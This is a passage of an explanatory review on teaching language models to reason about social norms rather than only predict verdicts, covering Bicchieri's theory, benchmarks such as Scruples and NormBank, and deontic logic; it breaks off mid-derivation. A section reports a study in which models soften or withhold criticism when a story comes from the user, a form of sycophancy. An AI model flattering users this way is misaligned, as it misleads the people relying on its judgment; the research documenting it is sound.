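# Reasoning about social norms as a goal for language models: what it requires beyond judging individual actions

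## What social norms are, and how language models came to judge actions

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group prefer to follow because they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to. Most of these rules are unwritten. In some train carriages, for example, passengers avoid phone calls even though no law forbids them, and someone who takes a call will get disapproving looks from other passengers. People learn many of these rules by living among others and seldom have to state them.

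Users ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how to turn down an invitation or whether an email sounds rude, and good answers depend on the same kind of rules. Since about 2020, researchers have trained and tested these models on verdicts, which are judgments about whether an action is acceptable or who was in the wrong. A model that correctly guesses the verdict on the phone call may still lack other knowledge that an experienced passenger has, such as which carriages the rule covers, whether a call from a hospital excuses the caller, and who is likely to object. Norm reasoning means working out such things and drawing conclusions from them.

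### Bicchieri's definition

Social scientists use the word "norm" for what most people do, for what the law requires and for what a person privately thinks right. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), blames this looseness for much of the dispute over whether norms influence behaviour at all. Her own definition rests on people's beliefs and preferences. Take a rule *R* (stay off the phone), a type of situation *S* (travelling in a quiet carriage) and a population *P*. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* knows that *R* exists and applies in *S*, and prefers to conform to it on condition of holding two beliefs:

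- an empirical expectation, that enough of *P* does conform to *R* in *S*;
- a normative expectation, that enough of *P* thinks one ought to conform to *R* in *S*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a milder and a stronger form of normative expectation. In the milder form, a person believes only that others expect conformity. In the stronger form, the person also believes that others may sanction behaviour, by rewarding people who follow the norm or penalising those who break it. Sanctions for a social norm are informal and range from gossip to ostracism, and some norms have none.

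"Enough" has no fixed value. People differ in how much conformity they need to see before they join in, and groups tolerate more deviation from some norms than from others. Only some people's behaviour counts, and Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, call these people the reference network. In their example, a father deciding when his daughter should marry may care about what the other families in the village, the elders and some distant relatives do and think, but not at all about people in other countries. For the passenger with a ringing phone, the network is probably everyone within earshot.

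A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, and it can differ from a person's own opinion. A passenger may think the rule against phone calls is silly but still keep quiet because the others seem to want quiet. Bicchieri predicts that when the two conflict, the expectation will guide behaviour. She cites social psychology studies in which people often act differently from their private views of what one should do.

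Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood disagree with Bicchieri about the role of private opinion. Under their 2013 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support the principle and a significant proportion know this. Suppose every passenger dislikes the silence but wrongly believes that the rest want it. Bicchieri would still call the rule a social norm, but Brennan and colleagues would not. If norms consist of shared attitudes, someone collecting data for a model could largely identify them by asking people for their opinions, but if norms depend on expectations, they would also need to ask people what they think others think.

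In Bicchieri's account, people mostly comply with norms automatically. Something in the situation calls up a default rule, and they follow it without first checking whether her conditions hold. Their beliefs become apparent when something contradicts them. For example, someone who tells the truth without thinking about it might see no reason to continue after learning that everyone else lies, which would show that their preference for honesty had always been conditional.

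### Habits, conventions, laws and moral convictions

The same kind of question, whether a person would carry on if others stopped, separates social norms from most related kinds of behaviour. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a habit, since Bicchieri points out that she would brush hers whatever she expected of other people.

Driving on the right is a convention. Drivers do it because they expect others to, and a driver who expected oncoming traffic on the right would move to the left. This empirical expectation is enough to sustain the convention, because each driver wants to avoid a crash, which is also what the group needs. Drivers would keep to their side even if nobody thought they ought to.

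With social norms, the two often diverge. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The carriage example fits this pattern if every passenger wants to make calls but hates listening to other people's. The table ranks the outcomes for two such passengers, with the first passenger's rank listed first.

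| What they do | No norm | Norm in force |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | second, second | best, best |
| First keeps quiet, second phones | worst, best | worst, third |
| First phones, second keeps quiet | best, worst | third, worst |
| Both phone | third, third | second, second |

Without a norm, each passenger does better by phoning, whether the neighbour is quiet (the best outcome rather than the second) or noisy (the third rather than the worst), so both phone. Learning that the neighbour always keeps quiet only makes calling more tempting, so an empirical expectation alone cannot sustain silence. Once a norm exists, a lone caller faces disapproval, or simply accepts that the others are entitled to expect quiet, and the outcome of calling alone drops from best to third. Each passenger now does best by matching the other. Silence and general chatter are both stable, and which one prevails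 depends on what people expect. Not every norm solves a dilemma like this. Bicchieri's own counterexample is honour killing, a norm that sanctions sustain despite the terrible harm to the families who follow it.

A social norm usually has no author or date, and nobody has written down its exact scope. By contrast, the state issues a law such as a speed limit, and its text specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is. Laws and norms can also conflict. For example, a country may forbid bribing officials even though bribery is common and tolerated there.

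For most people, refusing to hurt someone for no reason is a moral conviction that they hold whatever others do. Bicchieri tells moral norms from social ones by asking whether "others did it too" is a fair defence. It is for not paying one's dues, but not for killing a prisoner. She grants that the line between the two kinds of norm is open to debate.

Behaviour alone does not show which of these is the cause. Bicchieri and colleagues give the example of child marriage, which could persist because parents cannot afford to keep a daughter at home, because they think early marriage is right, or because they believe the village expects it. Each cause would need a different remedy. Rules that forbid something are even harder to detect, because obeying them produces no visible action. For example, train passengers may make no phone calls because a norm forbids it or because there is no signal.

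### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it on text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, the two models used in early research on verdicts, by hiding words in ordinary passages, having the model predict them, and adjusting the weights to make the right word more probable the next time. This teaches the model a good deal about language and some of what people write about how to behave. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task. To get verdicts, they add a final layer that computes a score for each possible verdict, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. They feed in stories whose verdicts they already know and adjust all the weights again,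 so that the verdict people gave receives a higher probability. This procedure doesn't require the model to produce the rule behind the verdict. Today's chatbots are far larger and learn mainly by predicting the next word, and a user can ask one who was in the wrong.

### Scruples

Before 2020, most work on machine ethics used either hand-written rules or small sets of examples. One set contained 1,387 right and wrong responses to everyday situations, drawn from the children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) instead used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done or are considering and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually as initials. The researchers collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgments from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019.

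Lourie and colleagues' task, "Who's in the Wrong?", is a form of verdict prediction, which means guessing the verdict that some group of people would give. The model reads the title and text of an anecdote and chooses among five answers. In a sample of the data, 54.4 per cent of individual judgments blamed the other person, 29.8 per cent blamed the anecdote's author, 8.9 per cent blamed nobody, 4.8 per cent blamed everybody, and 2.1 per cent asked for more information. The researchers counted only direct replies to the post, to keep the judgments more independent of one another. Because posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments, the researchers also recovered the original wording to keep the text from revealing the answer.

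To judge many of the stories, readers have to infer things the author does not say. One gym-goer has built a whole workout around a single machine and asks about etiquette. The post never mentions people waiting, so a reader has to infer that spending half an hour or more on one machine keeps others off it. Five of the nine voters blamed the author. In another story, a resident wants to tow a stranger's car from a crowded car park, having already told the driver not to park there, and 14 of 15 voters sided with the resident. A third author does not tip when collecting takeaway food and reports scoffs and dirty looks from the staff. Those are sanctions in Bicchieri's sense, but voters sided with the author three to two, so the staff and the forum may not have shared a norm.

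Lourie and colleagues also built a simpler test, the Dilemmas, to see whether long stories were the obstacle. It has 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions taken from the anecdotes, such as "not escorting my sister home" and "getting upset with customer service". Paid crowd workers marked the less ethical action in each pair.

The scores below are macro F1, where 1 is perfect. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with how often it gave that answer when that answer was correct. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare answer such as "everybody" counts as much as a common one.

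| Method | Anecdotes | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 0.161 | 0.342 |
| Best method based on word counts | 0.229 | 0.643 |
| RoBERTa, better of two versions | 0.305 | 0.783 |
| Human | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.707 | 0.846 |

To estimate the ceiling, Lourie and colleagues imagined a predictor given the exact share of the community that would choose each verdict on every anecdote. They then used the vote counts to estimate how well it would do. Even this predictor would miss some answers, because half the anecdotes have eight votes or fewer, and when opinion is divided, chance helps decide which verdict gets the most votes. Similarly, the human score is low because one person's answer poorly predicts how a divided crowd will vote. How to represent such division is a problem in its own right.

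The best model came within about 0.02 of the human score on the Dilemmas but fell 0.185 short on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the models had more trouble following complicated stories than making basic ethical judgments. That is plausible, but the Dilemmas are weak evidence of ethical judgment because they offer two options, compared with five for the anecdotes, and single words partly predict the answer. In the training data, "ruining" began the worse action in 92 of its 110 appearances and "lying" in 132 of 180, and a method that only counts words and short phrases scored 0.643. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its scores are no guide to what current models can do.

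Lourie and colleagues wrote that people must decide which norms to put into a system and that, separately, the system must be able to anticipate and understand the norms of the communities where it operates. Scruples addresses only the second problem. It is an exercise in descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgments people make. A model that predicted the forum's judgments perfectly would show what its users think, but not that they are right or that anyone should act on their views. The researchers added that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another, and urged developers to consider whose norms their own users live by. Others in the same circle of researchers soon went further with Social Chemistry 101, a collection of norms written as one-sentence rules of thumb, and Delphi, a model that answered moral questions from the public.

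The Scruples paper concludes that normative understanding "remains an important, unsolved problem", and an appendix gives one reason to think that better scores alone would not solve it. Lourie and colleagues wrote there that sorting behaviour into right and wrong is convenient, but that real norms are much more complex and decisions often have to balance conflicting concerns. They gave 20 of the Dilemmas to 1,000 more crowd workers and tested whether a few underlying traits, of the kind that some psychologists believe drive moral judgment, could explain the pattern of answers. The traits explained very little, possibly in part because the actions were paired at random, so the two were often unrelated and neither was clearly worse. The researchers suggested that future datasets might record more about the actions themselves, or about how people reach their conclusions.

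## Setting the goal: what reasoning about norms includes that verdicts leave out

A passenger in a quiet carriage answers the phone and talks for five minutes in an ordinary voice. A system that predicts verdicts has only to call this unacceptable. A passenger who understands the norm could also answer these questions:

- What is the rule? It could cover phone calls, all conversation, or any sound that carries to the next seat.
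- Whom does it bind? Adult passengers, certainly, but perhaps not a toddler or a conductor phoning ahead about a missed connection.
- What is it for? Presumably it lets people sleep, read and work.
- What would excuse a breach? A call from a hospital might. Such a fact is a defeater, meaning that it cancels or reverses the norm's usual verdict in a particular case.
- Who may object, and how? A neighbour can frown or ask the caller to step outside. Screaming at the caller would probably break a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when someone breaks another norm.
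- Does the rule hold elsewhere, for example in the next carriage, on a night bus or on trains in another country?
- What would follow if it changed? If several passengers began taking calls, the rest might stop expecting quiet, and the silence could collapse while the signs stayed up.

A system that reasons about norms should be able to answer these questions too, including for situations nobody has described to it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) list five similar requirements for moral competence: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Reasoning about norms also requires recognising missing information. Someone who hears only that a passenger took a call on a train should ask which carriage it was before judging.

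Kilov and colleagues complain that existing tests assess the verdict more than the reasoning and rely too much on prepared scenarios that highlight the relevant facts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 evaluation papers, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also object to the focus on matching human judgments.

### Two systems with the same verdicts

In a hypothetical set of a thousand verdicts, people judged adult train passengers talking aloud on the phone. They called this unacceptable in carriages with a "quiet" sign and acceptable in all others. Two systems reproduce every verdict. System A has learned a norm about disturbing other people, and System B has learned a railway regulation about phones.

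| Question | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | Make no noise that disturbs others | Use no phone where a sign forbids it |
| Whom does it bind? | Everyone in the carriage | Ticket holders |
| What is it for? | Rest and work | Compliance with the railway's terms |
| What would excuse a breach? | An urgent call, kept short | Permission from staff |
| Who may object? | Anyone within earshot | The conductor |
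| Does it hold elsewhere? | Wherever people go for quiet | Only under the same sign |
| What if the sign came down? | Little would change at first | Calls would be acceptable at once |

Two friends chatting loudly would break only A's rule, while a passenger making a silent video call in sign language would break only B's. The record doesn't show which system has understood the carriage's norms. Adding these two cases to it would distinguish A from B, but other rules would fit the longer record equally well and disagree about cases outside it.

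Real models also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) asked seven models to judge posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum behind Scruples, and to explain their answers. In one post, the poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, wanted the poster to buy emergency contraception for her because a shop employee had to unlock it. The poster told her to get it herself. The forum's top comment and GPT-3.5 both blamed the poster. The commenter thought far too much was at stake for a lesson in confidence, which should wait until the sister was buying a coffee. GPT-3.5 faulted the poster for a lack of empathy. If the sister had asked for a coffee instead, GPT-3.5's objection would still have applied but the commenter's would not, so the two could easily have disagreed.

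Reasoning about norms also includes knowing how people react to a breach, which a verdict on the breach does not test. The stories in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) vary the reaction to breaches of familiar norms such as not littering. In one variant the violator escapes any sanction, in another a bystander gently advises the violator not to do it again, and in another someone sanctions both the violator and the bystanders who let it pass. The verdict on littering is the same in each variant. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the wrongness of everyday breaches much as people did, but that all six models they tested predicted more sanctions than people expected.

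### What a verdict is about

In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research, Malle (2021) argues that "forbidden", "wrong" and "to blame" express different judgments. He distinguishes four kinds: evaluations, norm judgments, wrongness judgments and blame. Malle writes about moral norms, but the distinctions also apply to the carriage.

An evaluation rates something as good or bad, and people can evaluate almost anything. For example, a ringing phone is bad for someone trying to sleep, no matter who caused it. A norm judgment classifies an action as permitted, required or forbidden, usually before anyone has done it. People use norm judgments to teach, warn and persuade, as when one passenger tells another, "You can't take calls in here."

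Wrongness judgments concern things people have done on purpose, and they take account of the person's reasons. Answering a call from a hospital may not be wrong, even in a train carriage where calls are forbidden. Blame applies to the person, comes in degrees and extends to accidents. If a passenger forgets to silence their phone and it rings, they have not broken the rule on purpose, but other passengers may still blame them because they could easily have prevented it. When people decide how much to blame someone, they consider whether that person caused the event and meant to. If the person meant to, they consider why. If not, they consider whether the person could and should have prevented it.

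Malle's own evidence for separating norm judgments from wrongness comes from a dilemma in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Of the participants asked whether switching was permissible, 65 per cent said yes. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a second group should have called switching wrong, but 49 per cent did. To justify their answers, participants who judged permissibility mostly cited good or bad consequences, whereas those who judged wrongness more often cited norms and what the person was thinking.

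Other experiments found almost no difference between ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle suspects that the design of these experiments hid the differences, because participants judged actions already performed and used rating scales even for permissibility, which people usually treat as a yes-or-no matter. The distinction between norm judgments and wrongness judgments is therefore less well supported than the distinction between either of them and blame.

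Datasets of verdicts rarely reflect these distinctions. Users of the Reddit forum judge who is at fault, which is mainly a judgment about blame. Surveys of how appropriate people find a behaviour come closer to collecting norm judgments. A system could learn from such a survey that phone calls are inappropriate in quiet carriages and still be unable to judge how much to blame the owner of the forgotten phone. It would need facts about causes, intentions and precautions, which the survey didn't include.

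### How well models predict verdicts

Language models now predict average judgments of everyday behaviour in the United States very well when the behaviour is described briefly. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or talking on the phone on a bus. Each of 555 American raters (the matching number is a coincidence) scored 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario to estimate the average rating Americans would give, and averaged its answers.

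GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89) and missed the average by 0.68 points on a typical scenario. Strimling and colleagues also measured how far each person's own ratings were from the average, and all 555 people had larger errors than the model. Because GPT-4.5 could answer in decimals and the raters could not, the researchers also rounded its estimates to whole numbers, and it still beat 553 of the 555. With the same rounding, three models released later in 2025 also beat most of the raters: Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 per cent, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent.

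These percentages overstate how well the models did relative to people, because the researchers asked the models for the group's average but asked the people for their own view. Suppose half the raters give phone calls on a bus a 2, the other half give them a 6, and everyone knows opinion is split this way. Each rater is then two points away from the average of 4, so a model that answered 4.5 would score better than all of them, even though any of them could have given the exact average if asked.

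Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that someone who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard as they perceive it, so each rating is itself an estimate of the consensus. That is probably true of many scenarios, but it is least convincing for contested norms, where people know that others disagree with them. The objection applies only to the comparison with individuals and doesn't affect the models' close fit to the average ratings.

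GPT-4.5's largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72. The other three models came within about a point of the human rating, but all four made some of the same mistakes. They rated kissing at the cinema between 6.11 and 7.53, against a human average of 4.57, and mumbling at the cinema between 1.04 and 1.92, against 4.00. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models rated mumbling by its usual bad reputation and failed to account for its being the considerate way to talk during a film. If so, the models failed on one of the questions about the carriage, which was what the rule is for. The researchers call their interpretations speculative and did not test this one.

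Agreement was much lower on the Reddit posts, where the stories are long and the verdicts concern blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023 and treated the verdict of the highest-scoring comment as the forum's answer. That comment cleared the post's author in 76.4 per cent of cases, so a model that cleared everyone would match most of the verdicts. The researchers therefore measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. GPT-4 came closest to the forum, with an alpha of only 0.34.

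GPT-4's verdicts were consistent when it judged the same posts twice (alpha = 0.85), so random answers don't explain the low score. Several models strongly favoured certain verdicts. Llama 2 blamed the author in 79.2 per cent of posts, while Mistral 7B cleared everybody in 39.4 per cent and blamed everybody in 35.5 per cent. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma almost never answered that more information was needed.

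Several things besides weak judgment could explain the gap between these results and the survey results. The prompt gave the models the forum's definitions and asked for their own verdict, so the experiment measured agreement with the forum more than the ability to predict it. A single top comment is also a less stable target than an average of dozens of ratings. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though newer ones still disagree with one another. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, comment on the narrator's conduct in 200 posts from the same forum. The share of narrators they judged to be in the wrong ranged from 58 per cent for Qwen 2.5 to 94 per cent for Claude.

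### Whether accurate prediction would be enough

Someone impressed by the survey results could argue that reasoning about norms is just predicting verdicts well enough. Suppose a program could report, for any situation and community, what share of the members would accept an action. A user could find the scope of the carriage rule by changing one detail at a time, asking about a conductor, a whisper or a text message. Adding a hospital to the story would reveal a defeater. Objecting to a call is itself an action, so the program could also judge a stranger who tells the caller to hang up, and these verdicts would reveal the metanorms. If the verdicts depended on volume and never on the device, the user would have good evidence of what the rule is for. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm consists only of people's knowledge, preferences and expectations, so a program that captured all of these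 would seem to leave nothing out. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives prediction an even larger role by modelling individual human minds as pre-trained language models.

For the argument to work, the program would have to predict what people expect of one another as well as what they think themselves, because private opinion can differ from what people believe others want. With that added, the argument seems right that anyone with enough patience could recover the norms from an ideal predictor.

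It proves little about existing predictors, because it assumes accuracy in every situation and every community, which no finite set of recorded verdicts can establish. Systems A and B would both look perfect on the record of a thousand cases. The assumption already fails for communities. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. Within a society, the models were good at telling more acceptable behaviour from less acceptable, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 between their estimates and the ratings. They were poor at telling which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. For using a mobile phone, GPT-5's correlation was 0.12, so its estimates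 gave little indication of where the rule is stricter.

Past verdicts are a less reliable guide when a norm is new. Suppose a railway opens a carriage where passengers may take calls but may not eat hot food. Nobody has judged any action there yet, so a system that only carried over old verdicts would wrongly condemn phone calls and allow hot soup. A passenger who reads the notice can work out that a cold sandwich is allowed, guess that the railway wants to prevent strong smells, and so hesitate to eat ripe cheese even though it is cold.

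A language model could also read the notice and predict what passengers would say about the cheese. Researchers can test this ability by inventing norms that appear in no training text. A model that succeeded would be deriving verdicts from a rule and its likely purpose, which is norm reasoning even if the model works by predicting the next word. High scores on familiar norms would not show that a model can do this.

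Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can tell how norms have changed, using 120 scenarios that an earlier survey had covered in 26 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003. They asked each model to estimate the average rating today and twenty years ago, then checked whether the direction of change was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65 per cent of the scenarios, GPT-5 for 52 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 for 50 per cent and GPT-5.4 for 46 per cent. Always guessing that the norm had loosened would have scored 56 per cent.

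So three of the four models, all of which estimate present-day norms well within a society, showed almost no ability to estimate how those norms had changed. The two surveys had different respondents and used somewhat different instruments, so part of the measured change may not be real. There was also no human comparison, and people might do no better at recalling the norms of 2003. The task is also about past change, whereas the last question about the carriage is about what would happen next if the rule changed. Still, a predictor that was accurate in every situation would have passed the task.

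The remaining test is to ask for reasons. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish two tasks. The first is to predict *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that a member of population *π* will give judgment *j* on question *q*. The second is to take a question *q* and a theory *T* and give a judgment *j* with a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from *T*'s principles and the relevant features of the case. Kierans and colleagues have ethical theories such as utilitarianism in mind, but *T* could equally be the norms of a railway carriage. They argue that a model can succeed at either task while failing at the other. It might match a population's judgments without a valid justification for any of them, or reason correctly from *T* to a conclusion that the population rejects.

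People write down their reasons as well as their verdicts, so a model can learn to predict both, but a predicted reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data.

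One way to make progress on this problem is to change the facts and check whether the model's verdict changes as its stated reason implies. If the reason for objecting to the phone call is that the noise disturbs other passengers, the verdict should change when the carriage is otherwise empty, but not when the noise comes from a film playing on a laptop instead. More generally, the verdict should stay the same when the only changes are irrelevant to that reason.

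Li and colleagues found a change of the second sort. They showed each model the same Reddit post twice, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. In the second version, the models withheld between 27.7 per cent (Claude) and 46.3 per cent (Llama) of the critical judgments they had made of the unnamed narrator. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer. The narrator's conduct was identical in both versions, and Li and colleagues scored the judgment separately from the tone, so softer wording alone does not explain the change. Sparing someone's feelings is also a norm, and a tactful person might say less to the narrator's face. The reply to the user therefore does not show whether the model found no breach or found one and left it out.

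A system that reasons about norms should therefore give answers that fit together. Its verdict should follow from the rule it states, its exceptions should fit the purpose it gives, and all of these should change consistently when the facts change. A system may achieve this by prediction or otherwise, but we cannot tell that it has from its verdicts on familiar cases.

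## Choosing a form in which to write down a norm

People can check whether a verdict follows from a rule only if they can see the rule. Developers can leave norms unwritten in the model's weights or write them down in several forms, either as training data or as a store that the model consults. The table shows the quiet-carriage norm in each form.

| Form | The quiet-carriage norm |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb with labels | "It's rude to take phone calls in a quiet carriage." Bad; legal; strong pressure against; 75–90 per cent agree |
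| Structured frame | Setting: train. Environment: "quiet" sign. Role: passenger. Behaviour: talking on the phone. Label: unexpected |
| Deontic logic | O¬*c* (it ought to be that the passenger does not call) |
| Record of expectations | Most passengers believe that the others stay off the phone and disapprove of calls |
| No explicit form | Nothing written; the model answers when someone asks |

The forms differ in how precisely they specify the norm, how many situations they cover, how easily someone can correct a mistake, and how much an outsider can inspect.

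### Rules of thumb

A rule of thumb is a one-sentence judgment of an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 of them, based on 104,000 one-sentence situations taken from the titles of Reddit posts and advice columns and from short everyday stories. Crowd workers wrote one to five rules for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it, so a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific.

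Several rules can apply to one situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the collection includes the rules that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. It does not rank them.

Workers then separated the action in each rule from the judgment and labelled the rule with 12 attributes. Some attributes tie the rule to the situation, such as who should follow it. Others record how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, what share of people probably agree, and which moral concerns are involved, such as care or fairness. Separate labels preserve distinctions that a single verdict would lose. For example, workers reported strong pressure about some actions that they considered morally neutral.

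Forbes and colleagues also trained language models to write rules for new situations. If *s* is the situation, *r* the rule and *b* its labels, a model learns two main tasks:

- *p*(*r*, *b* | *s*): given the situation, choose the labels and write a rule that fits them;
- *p*(*r* | *s*, *b*): given the situation and the labels, write a rule that fits both.

The researchers turned each label into a special token, joined the situation, labels and rule into one string, and trained the model to predict the string piece by piece. A user could then enter "taking a call in a quiet carriage", specify a social norm that most people accept, and get a suitable rule. Human raters gave the best model 2.78 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3 when it generated its own labels, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random. The models were worse at matching labels they were given. When the researchers specified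 the level of agreement, GPT-2 XL, the most consistent model, had an F1 score of only 0.38. Newer models would probably do better.

Anyone who can read and write can add or inspect a rule of thumb, so this form covers many situations with little effort. Correcting the rules is harder, because about 260,000 of them are distinct and someone who rewrites one about phone calls may leave a dozen similar ones unchanged. The form is also imprecise. "It's rude to take phone calls in a quiet carriage" gives the verdict and a rough scope, but a reader has to guess whether it applies to the conductor or to a whispered call.

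### Structured frames

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) records the scope of each norm explicitly. Following the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a stage performance, it describes each situation by its setting, its environment, and the roles, attributes and behaviour of the people in it. Workers received a setting and a behaviour, then named conditions that would make the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is checking in. *NormBank* contains 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

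Asking for contrasting conditions brings defeaters into the data, and Ziems and colleagues call norms that have them non-monotonic. It is okay for a waiter to drink soda, and it is usually okay to drink soda while working, but it is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Nobody could work out the third judgment by combining the first two. The carriage norm might need these entries:

- passenger AND "quiet" sign AND talking on the phone: unexpected;
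- conductor AND "quiet" sign AND phoning ahead about a missed connection: okay;
- passenger AND "quiet" sign AND answering a hospital: okay.

These entries specify whom the rule binds, where it holds and what excuses a breach, but not its purpose or who may object. A developer can correct one condition without changing the others, or list every norm that mentions religion or gender. Such attributes, including age and country, appear in 24 per cent of the norms, and Ziems and colleagues suggest giving the people affected control over auditing them.

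This precision has drawbacks. Somebody has to think of the conditions, and a long chain of ANDs and ORs soon becomes unwieldy. Other people judged only 55 per cent of a sample of the human-written entries fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. For example, one annotator considered honouring one's ancestors normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. A trained model can fill some of the gaps. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 72.1 per cent on pairs of settings and behaviours absent from its training data.

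*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) places each norm in a short story about someone pursuing a goal. Each of the 12,000 stories has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, an action that fulfils the intention while following the norm, another that fulfils it by breaking the norm, and a consequence of each action. In a carriage version, Ana's sister rings while Ana is on the train, and Ana wants to know where to meet her. She could text back and get an answer without disturbing anyone, or she could take the call, after which a neighbour asks her to step outside. This form shows how to reach a goal without breaking the norm and how others may react if someone breaks it.

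Emelin and colleagues also used the stories to measure whether a written norm helps a model. They trained RoBERTa to label actions as moral or immoral and tested it on stories without the words that most strongly hinted at the label. It was right 79 per cent of the time when given only the action, 88 per cent when also given the norm, and 92 per cent with the situation and intention added. The gain from adding the norm is good evidence that the model related the action to the norm. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99 per cent, but this is poor evidence of reasoning, because the story writers tended to give good actions happy endings and the model could have relied on the tone.

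Writing a suitable action was harder. One model was given the norm that pets should be on a leash and an owner who wanted to tire out his border collie. It wrote that he took the dog for a long, exhausting walk, without mentioning a leash. Raters found that the actions this model wrote followed or broke the norm as instructed in 66 per cent of cases. Chaining several specialised models raised this to 89 per cent.

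### Deontic logic

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is meant to determine exactly what follows from a norm, which sentences and frames do not. Researchers have long used it in work on normative multi-agent systems, in which independent programs, called agents, interact under norms that constrain what they do. As Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) explain in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, developers typically give such agents their norms in advance, as logical formulas.

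The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the best-known system, standard deontic logic. O*p* means that *p* ought to be the case, and *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. One can picture a set of acceptable worlds in which everyone meets their obligations. Then O*p* is true if *p* holds in all of them. Besides ordinary logic, the system has three principles:

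- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*): if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and *p* ought to be the case, then so ought *q*;
- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*: obligations do not conflict;
- if *p* is provable, so is O*p*.

The first and third together yield a rule called inheritance, by which anything that follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If *q* follows logically from *p*, then *p* → *q* is provable, so O(*p* → *q*) is too, and therefore O*p* → O*q*.

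This causes trouble as soon as the carriage has a rule about what to do when another rule is broken. Calls are forbidden, but a passenger who calls anyway ought to speak softly. The second rule is known as contrary-to-duty, because it applies only once someone has broken another duty. People find nothing odd about it. Let *c* stand for "the passenger calls" and *s* for "the passenger calls and speaks softly".

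1. O¬*c*: calls are forbidden.
2. *c* → O*s*: if the passenger calls, the passenger ought to call softly.
3. *c*: the passenger calls.
4. O*s*, from 2 and 3.
5. *s* → *c*, because calling softly is a way of calling.
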